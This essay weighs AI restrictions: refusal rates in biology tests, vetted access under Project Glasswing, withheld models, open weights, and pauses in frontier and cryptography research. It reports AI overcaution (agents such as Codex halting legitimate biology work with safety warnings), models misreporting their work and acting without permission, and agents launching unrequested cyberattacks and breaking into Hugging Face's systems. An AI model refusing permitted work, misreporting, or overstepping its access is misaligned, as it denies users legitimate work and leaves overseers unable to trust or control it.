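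A third set of tests is much more reassuring. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, put 542 questions written by 15 experts to 52 models. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and even the most restrictive answered 75% of them. The harmless questions that models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Refusals of dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. SecureBio also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added a filter, with no effect on harmless ones, so *b* was close to zero for that change.

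The three tests probably gave different results because they used different kinds of tasks. SecureBio tested questions like those a student or doctor might ask, while the other two teams asked models to design or analyse something. Filters seem to be stricter about design and analysis, and a refusal does more damage in such work because a project can have many steps. If a filter wrongly blocks 3% of steps at random, a project with 20 steps has a 46% chance of being blocked at least once. So *b* may be tiny for a student with a question and very large for a laboratory that wants an agent to analyse an experiment overnight.

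Complaints from biologists fit this pattern. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes how the coding agent Codex, left to work through the night before a deadline in August, stopped partway with a safety warning. The writer had reported a similar problem about a year earlier. Another post, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, says that the warnings became common with GPT-5.6 and appeared even when the user was debugging code or summarising results. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers behind BioSecBench-Refusal, says of his work with frontier AI in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration". Satisfied users seldom write such posts, so these complaints show what kind of work is affected but not how much of it.

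Security researchers have a similar problem, since they ask many of the same questions as criminals. Safeguards meant to stop criminals can therefore block researchers too, so Anthropic now lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of them.

Measuring how much misuse refusals prevent is even harder. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists or state-backed groups from using Claude for risky biology. One user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Anthropic stressed that intentions are hard to judge because vaccine research uses many of the same methods, and it named nobody for fear of harming legitimate work. If the company can't tell whether these requests were misuses after a long investigation,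 a filter is unlikely to classify them correctly in a second. Leong reports that Claude Fable 5, a later model, rejects such dual-use requests entirely. This probably raises *h*, but it also blocks everyone who studies these viruses for good reasons.

When one model refuses a request, some people will turn to another. This reduces both *b* and *h*, and may reduce *h* more for people willing to spend time looking. No open-weight model in SecureBio's tests refused even half of the dangerous questions, and SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. It concludes that the strongest safeguards offer little practical security while capable open-weight models answer freely.

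### Vetted access and Project Glasswing

A company can vet users instead of judging each request. SecureBio classed 149 of its questions as ones that models should answer for verified researchers but refuse to answer for the public. If the checks work, *b* falls a lot and *h* hardly changes, but if honest users can't get through them, *b* stays high. OpenAI offers biologists such a programme, Trusted Access, but according to one of the forum posts, it seemed to be open only to people in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to join.

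The largest trial of vetted access so far has been in computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to about 50 organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about AI, thought this was justified. His post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

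The defenders who got access gained much from it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report, says that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 using Claude Opus 4.6, the kind of model still available outside the scheme. The two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the comparison suggests that the older model was a poor substitute for the newer one in this work.

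Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixing flaws turned out to be much slower than finding them. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the disclosures were only weeks old, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

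The gap had grown by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public records by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
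| Marked as fixed | 217 |

After seven months, about 4% of the confirmed flaws were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had checked 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones.

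Companies that repaired their own code did much better. Customers of another Anthropic tool used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. According to Anthropic, this is because a company can correct its own software, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to report it and wait for a volunteer to fix it.

Giving Mythos Preview to more people who wanted to scan the same open-source projects would have produced more reports but few extra fixes. Organisations that had private software and engineers to repair it lost more by not having access to the model. The partners named at the launch were mostly very large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, still a tiny fraction of the organisations that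 criminals attack. *Asymmetry by Design* had warned of this problem for hospitals, schools and water utilities.

These organisations still benefited, since they use Windows, Firefox and other products that the partners were repairing. They could also scan their own code with public models, which find many flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones. A hospital may therefore have lost little if it runs mainly standard software, but a lot if it has its own unusual programs. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of this loss.

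It is also unknown how much harm the restriction prevented. It kept attackers from using Mythos Preview through ordinary accounts, but Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon. The benefit of a head start depends on how many flaws people fix before that happens, and they seem to have fixed few in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the complaint that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws the project found. This could mean that the flaws were never very dangerous, or that keeping the model from attackers worked.

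The scheme also creates a danger, because a list of thousands of serious, unfixed flaws is extremely valuable to a thief. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, called it "a big target" in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026). Ed Skoudis, who runs a security-testing company, was more hopeful in the same article. He said that defenders are always behind and that this was a chance to get ahead.

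Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. In late May it expected to release Mythos within weeks, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. The company planned to wait until it had much stronger safeguards. Vetted users could work with the model in the meantime, but vetting was not a replacement for refusals and filters.

### Withholding a model

Withholding a model from everyone outside the company that developed it affects its good uses as well as its bad ones. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a short prompt with several fairly convincing paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The company first released a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model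 in November.

The nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably did little harm or good. The model was too unreliable for most practical work, so its main users were researchers, who could study the smaller versions in the meantime. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Since anyone could already download a similar model by then, this lack of evidence suggests that the danger was small, rather than that the delay had prevented misuse.

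On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in an interview that it had also become more likely to mislead users about what it had done and to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. These dangers differ from misuse because an honest user could suffer from both.

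Customers never got GPT-6.1, but they soon got a better model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the meantime, customers could use GPT-6 Astra or a rival's model. If GPT-6.1 would have been worth 10% more to them than the best of these, going without it for 50 days lost them the equivalent of five days' use. The true loss was probably smaller, since the launch was not due until October. This loss is about as small as it can be when a frontier model is withheld, because customers had a good substitute and the delay was short.

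The benefit of withholding GPT-6.1 also depends on how safe the substitutes are. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, at significantly higher rates than two earlier OpenAI models. Customers who couldn't get GPT-6.1 kept using Astra, so withholding GPT-6.1 prevented only the harm it would have caused beyond Astra's. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for that difference.

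The replacement did not fully solve the problem either. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 did what people wanted about as well as GPT-6 on most tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. One of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 was that it failed to tell users honestly about its work. The delay spared customers a model that OpenAI considered worse than its predecessor, but 50 days were not enough to produce one that was clearly better behaved.

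Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop the company from running it. That summer, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mint reports that many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI never meant to release. For harm of this kind, *h* is close to zero unless the company also limits how it uses the model internally.

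### Keeping the weights private

A company can also offer a model as a service without publishing its weights. Most people who use AI to write, program or look things up would lose little if no company published weights, because they use a hosted service already. Others have reasons to want a copy of their own:

- A hospital or law firm may not be allowed to send confidential records to another company, but it can run a downloaded model on its own computers.
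- People in countries where a service is unavailable can still use a model that they have downloaded.
- Researchers can examine and retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues published theirs so that others could study how removing part of the training text changes what a model does.
- Nobody can withdraw the model or change it without warning. SecureBio found that the refusals of hosted models shifted from one day to the next, which is awkward for anyone who needs a result to be repeatable.

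O'Brien and colleagues add that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Open weights also put downward pressure on the prices of hosted services, so even people who never download a model may gain. These benefits are real but hard to add up, and how much a rule against publishing weights would reduce them depends on the user. For a company that mainly wants a cheap chatbot, *b* might be a few per cent. For a researcher who needs to look inside the model, a hosted service may be no substitute, although an older open-weight model might be.

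Harm from an open-weight model is also harder to limit than harm from a hosted one. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its filters. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can do none of this, and it can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than it thought. Filtering the training material therefore matters more for open-weight models, because the developer has to build in any protection before publication, and people who download the model can try to remove it for as long as they like.

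Being unable to undo a release is a reason for caution, but how much depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stays useful for five quarters. It does 10 units of good a quarter as a hosted service and 12 with open weights. There is a probability *p* that it is dangerous, in which case misuse does 40 units of harm a quarter. People discover this at the end of the first quarter, and a company that hosts the model then shuts it down. The expected results are:

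| Policy | Expected net benefit | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | 60 − 200*p* | 58.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Host the model and never publish | 50 − 80*p* | 49.2 | 46.0 | 42.0 |
| Host it for a quarter, then publish if it seems safe | 58 − 88*p* | 57.1 | 53.6 | 49.2 |

Publishing immediately is best only if *p* is below about 1.8%. Above that, it is better to host the model first and publish later. Keeping the weights private permanently is never the best policy in this example, because the company is assumed to learn everything it needs to know from three months of hosting. In practice it would learn less, because some dangers appear only when people can alter the model and remove its safeguards, and others take longer than three months to appear. If the company learned nothing from hosting, waiting would only delay the same risk.

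The example also assumes that there is only one developer. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, keeping the weights private prevents almost no misuse, while people who wanted to study or adapt this model still lose something. The first company to publish a model with a new dangerous ability has a much larger effect than the tenth. A rule that applied only to models more capable than the best existing open-weight ones would therefore have a better *h*/*b* than a rule against publishing any weights, and it would leave most of today's users with what they already have. Moonshot's stated aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a voluntary version of this rule that covers only hacking.

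Such a rule would get weaker with every release. Each model published just below the limit stays available permanently, and one developer that ignores the limit raises it for everyone else. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that help find flaws, according to The Indian Express. If China adopted them and they covered published weights, they would apply in the country whose companies make the best open-weight models, but they would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

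## Slowing or closing off frontier AI research

Limits on release leave an AI company free to keep building stronger models. In the autumn of 2026, companies and officials began to limit the research itself in one narrow field, using AI to break encryption, and to argue about slowing all frontier AI research. The narrow case is easier to judge because it has already produced results.

### Using AI to break encryption

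Cryptographers trust an encryption method after experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so these attacks are a normal part of making encryption safe. This work matters more than usual now because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. Governments are switching to *post-quantum* methods, which should resist such a machine. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to convert the rest.

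HAWK, a candidate for one of the new methods, is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a selection process. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that badly weakened HAWK.

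HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two mathematicians had shown that certain symmetries in the grid would cut the attacker's problem to about half its size, but they knew of none that worked against HAWK until Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version, which exists only as a practice target, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that Anthropic's program can recover a key for that version in under four hours on a 96-core server. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, but their safety margin was much smaller.

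The model worked on this for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not a specialist in lattices.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day because any repair would have made it too big or too slow to compete, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack gave criminals nothing to exploit, and it spared software makers from adopting a weak scheme and having to replace it later. A ban on this research would have lost that benefit without preventing any misuse.

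On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper describes a quantum computing method for solving some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST has adopted. The method beats older ones only when keys are far longer than anyone uses. It would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ basic units, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

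The papers are still useful to defenders. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a statement from Anthropic that the attack lowers its long-term confidence in the *structured* lattices that both standards use, while the other three papers raise its confidence in *unstructured* ones. A group of 21 cryptographers reviewed the work and advised everyone to continue the switch, recommended building systems that can replace a broken method quickly, and asked NIST to adopt more methods based on different mathematics. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, since nothing else would make it more trustworthy. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing could hardly be better, because the world is choosing its new methods now.

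### Pausing that research

A weakness in something people already use is a harder case. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. Both companies plan to convert their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

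Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused research on AI-powered cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. A source said that Anthropic had been holding off since October. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. The NSA, which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial models can do and give the agency a first look at important findings. It is not yet clear whether these will become formal requirements.

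The best-known opponent of slowing the work is Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her part in founding modern cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose dangerous findings. But she opposes slowing the search for them, arguing that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

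Whether she is right depends mainly on how soon somebody else would find the same weakness. Suppose, with invented dates, that a bank will replace its old encryption by the start of 2031, or by the start of 2029 if someone warns it now, and that a hostile government will find the weakness on its own at the start of 2030.

If American companies do no research, the bank is vulnerable for a year. If they find the weakness and warn the bank, it finishes in time. But if the finding leaks at the start of 2027, the bank is vulnerable for two years. The research therefore reduces the expected time at risk if the chance of a leak is below 50%. If the hostile government would not have found the weakness until after 2031, the research only adds risk.

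The evidence so far suggests that others would not take long to catch up. The attack on HAWK cost about as much as a junior programmer's salary and needed no specialist. SecureBio estimated from its biology tests that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap in mathematics is similar, a pause by three American companies would gain months, while replacing old encryption takes years. The gap could be larger, because unreleased models may be further ahead. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not.

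Limits on foreign access may speed this up. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on the joint statement in *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, where researchers complain that many Chinese firms can't use the leading foreign models and that asking about security can get an account suspended. They conclude that China needs first-rate models of its own. American chip limits have had a similar effect on Huawei.

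A pause limited to attacks on old methods would make more sense than the one Reuters describes. Once defenders know that an old method is weak and have started to replace it, a second attack on it helps them much less than the first did, though it could still help a thief. But finding a flaw in a replacement such as ML-KEM before most of the world depends on it would be very valuable, and a general standstill in cryptography research would prevent that too.

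Keeping the details secret forfeits fewer benefits than stopping the research, because a bank can change its encryption without knowing how the attack works. But without the details, the bank can't judge how urgent the change is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks", according to The Block. A network like Ethereum has no central owner who could receive a confidential briefing and order an upgrade. The NSA's proposed first look is also a problem because an agency that breaks foreign codes might want some weaknesses to stay open for a while.

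### Proposals to slow the whole frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

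Amodei proposed *pacing* the frontier. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, defines this as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while people continue to use AI. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside each company first, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and finally one that included China. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

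Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Today's models show these behaviors, and researchers can study them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if companies used the time well.

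On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the overall pace of development and the use of AI to build stronger AI. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own promises of a 14-day wait and a six-week delay in training are small trials of the same ideas.

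A waiting period is well targeted because it restricts the use that worries Amodei most and does not have to keep the model from customers. But it still delays later models, including their good uses.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, instead calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China to slow down together. His group would want research to resume only if those talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

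They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Lifland's group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. Zvi is harsher in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risk small without really arguing for it. He also objects that Anthropic's plan to lead by example involves racing towards superintelligence. None of them has a measurement of how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

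### How much of AI's benefit depends on the frontier

All these proposals let people keep the AI they have, so the loss is only what newer models would have added.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that this loss is small because people can have nearly all the benefits they hope for without building superhuman general systems. He would stop AI that combines very high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on its own. He recommends instead what he calls tool AI, which might be highly capable in one subject, or broadly useful but under close human control.

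He is probably right about most of what people do with AI today. Someone who wants a letter rewritten or a spreadsheet explained would hardly notice if progress stopped. Many organisations already choose a cheaper or open-weight model over the best one, which suggests the last few months of progress are worth less to them than the difference in price.

Some work does need the newest models, as Mozilla's search for flaws in Firefox showed. In mathematics, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids, by the time of Amodei's first essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes this as the clearest sign of how far ahead the two leading American companies are. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathematicians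 had been trying older models on hard problems for years without coming close to these results.

Whether these results count against Aguirre depends on which models his rule would forbid. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that spent 60 hours on HAWK with only occasional guidance and found something the specialists had missed. His claim looks fairly strong if the rule still allows models like that, because people then keep most of the recent mathematics. If it forbids them, the claim fails in mathematics and computer security unless someone can build specialised systems that do as well.

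A delay in pure mathematics may do little damage. The Riemann hypothesis remained open for another year, and hardly anyone was worse off in practice. The cryptography results are more urgent because defenders need them before attackers get them.

A delay could do the most damage in medicine, which is also where the need for frontier models is least clear. AlphaFold, one of AI's greatest successes in biology, does very little besides predict the shapes of proteins, and it won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre wants more systems of this kind. Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, came from AI that Insilico Medicine had built for drug discovery. The company had the molecule by 2021, and the drug is still in trials.

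Slow clinical trials only partly support the common argument that faster AI would not help much. If a trial takes five years, a discovery that comes a year late still leads to a cure a year late. The delay is harmless only if there are already more promising drugs than hospitals and companies can test, because a new drug would then have had to wait to be tested anyway.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI were going to prevent half of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 2.6 million more deaths, which later progress could not undo. This is the strongest reason to oppose a long pause, but it depends on a forecast and on the assumption that general models would find cures that specialised ones would miss.

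Aguirre's claim is therefore plausible for the benefits people already have but unproven for future ones such as cures. The case for pacing holds even if the claim is false for cures, as long as the delay is short compared with the years of life that a safer launch would protect.

### The size of a delay

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the length would grow about 3.2-fold in six months, to about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. With a six-month halt, it would stay at 27 hours.

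| Complete halt of | Task length, compared with no halt |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 92% |
| 6 weeks | 77% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 1 year | 10% |

The last row assumes that the trend would have continued for a whole year, which is far from certain.

The table doesn't show how much benefit people would lose, because a model that can't do a two-week job can still do everything it did before. Suppose AI's benefits are worth 100 units a year now and each doubling adds 10. After a six-month halt, people would be getting 100 units a year instead of about 117, a loss of 14%. If each doubling instead raises AI's value by 50%, the loss would be about half. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The larger loss is more likely if long tasks include most of scientific research, and less likely if people mainly want quick answers.

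The size of the loss depends even more on whether developers catch up afterwards. In the first version of the example, people lose about 4 units during the six months. If developers then catch up at once, people lose nothing more. If developers stay six months behind where they would have been, people lose about 17 units in every later year for as long as the doubling continues.

The steps that Amodei has proposed would have much smaller effects than a six-month halt. Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how far they would push back two milestones, and assumed that the waiting periods would apply to every improvement in a model:

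| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The delays probably grow as AI does more of the research. A company that always works with a model two weeks out of date doesn't lose much while people do most of the thinking, but it loses more when the newest model is much faster than the previous one.

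Pacing might not delay companies. Parrack points out that OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the release it cancelled, and has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A company that moved more steadily might avoid some of these problems and make faster progress overall. But the evidence comes mostly from one company, and it doesn't show that a slower OpenAI would have avoided the failures. If being more careful did make companies faster, there would also be less need for a law requiring them to slow down.

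### Catching up after a pause

Developers can catch up after a pause because chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He suspects that his model slightly underestimates the delay, but it would still be less than a week, and presumably the same is true for useful capabilities. A pause that developers can easily make up for therefore sacrifices few benefits and does little to postpone danger.

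A more serious worry among opponents of a pause is that capabilities would jump when it ended. Suppose research continues during a six-month halt in training, and developers then make up the lost ground within a month. Models would go from handling 27-hour tasks to handling tasks of more than 86 hours in a few weeks instead of half a year. Evaluators would have little time to examine the models in between.

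This matters because incidents involving weaker models serve as warnings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did minimal damage, and the incident persuaded much of the industry to take the danger seriously. If the industry had skipped that level of ability, the first such incident might have involved agents that could do far more damage.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. A halt in training alone leaves companies free to prepare, so it produces the largest jump. Lifland favours a limit on the computing power companies use for all their research, which also slows the flow of new ideas. But companies would still buy chips to serve customers, and could move them to research as soon as the limit ended. Raising the limit in steps would prevent this, much as the adjustable cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does. Amodei would also block the training or use of models that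 reach a dangerous level without matching improvements in safety. Lifland's group thinks this is the wrong method for now, and he warns that arguments over which models to block will be hard to avoid, because nobody knows how to assess the risks well.

A six-month pause that ended in a jump in capabilities would still be worthwhile if researchers had used the time to learn enough from existing models to make the stronger ones safe. This would be true even if the pause hardly delayed the stronger models.

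### Rivalry with China

Most opponents of slowing down say that China would not slow down. If only American companies do, the United States could lose the benefits of leading and its influence over how safely anyone builds AI. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

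China had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wanted its cooperation but also backed continued limits on the chips and chipmaking machines it can buy, according to The Indian Express. Still, the US and Chinese governments have cooperated a little. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down by itself without losing its main advantage, which is computing power. It has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, but its research lead is only a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the advantage in computing power because additional experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns.

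These figures give a rough limit on how far America could slow down alone. A company with 3.5 times its rival's computing power could match the rival's pace using about 29% of that power, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It would then progress about half as fast as it could, so a milestone two years away would take nearly four, but the American lead would not shrink. That delay is comparable to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but well short of the many years Lifland wants, which is why he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

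The calculation could be wrong for several reasons. Chinese companies can copy American discoveries faster than they could make their own. The nine-to-one ratio also overstates the gap if it counts as American the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack considers what would happen if chip limits failed or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. The study also assumes, without showing, that pacing makes AI safer. It shows only that the United States can probably adopt the policy without falling behind China.

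Parrack's point about theft supports pacing more directly. If China can steal an American company's model weights or learn its secrets, a lead of a few months can disappear immediately, and American companies are not on course to stop a determined government from doing so. A company that slows down has time to improve its security. If American companies developed new models more slowly, Chinese companies would also have fewer to copy, so some of the slowdown would probably spread to China without any agreement.

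### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Amodei leads one of the companies that would benefit if a slowdown froze everyone's position. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote his first essay, and Alberto mentions that some readers dismissed it as marketing. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for the leading developers to do safety work without giving up their commercial lead, which he considers an advantage. Customers might disagree, because companies that aren't racing one another have less reason to cut prices or improve their products.

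The motive doesn't settle whether the proposal is a good one, but the details of the rules could. A waiting period that applies only to models well beyond the current best would slow the leaders and let others catch up. Audits and resident evaluators favor the leaders, because they take up a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. A limit that each company negotiates based on the computing power it already uses would also favor the leaders.

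Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law is partly meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back products. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. A legislature could provide that support by setting one limit on research computing for all companies, high enough that a newcomer would take years to reach it.
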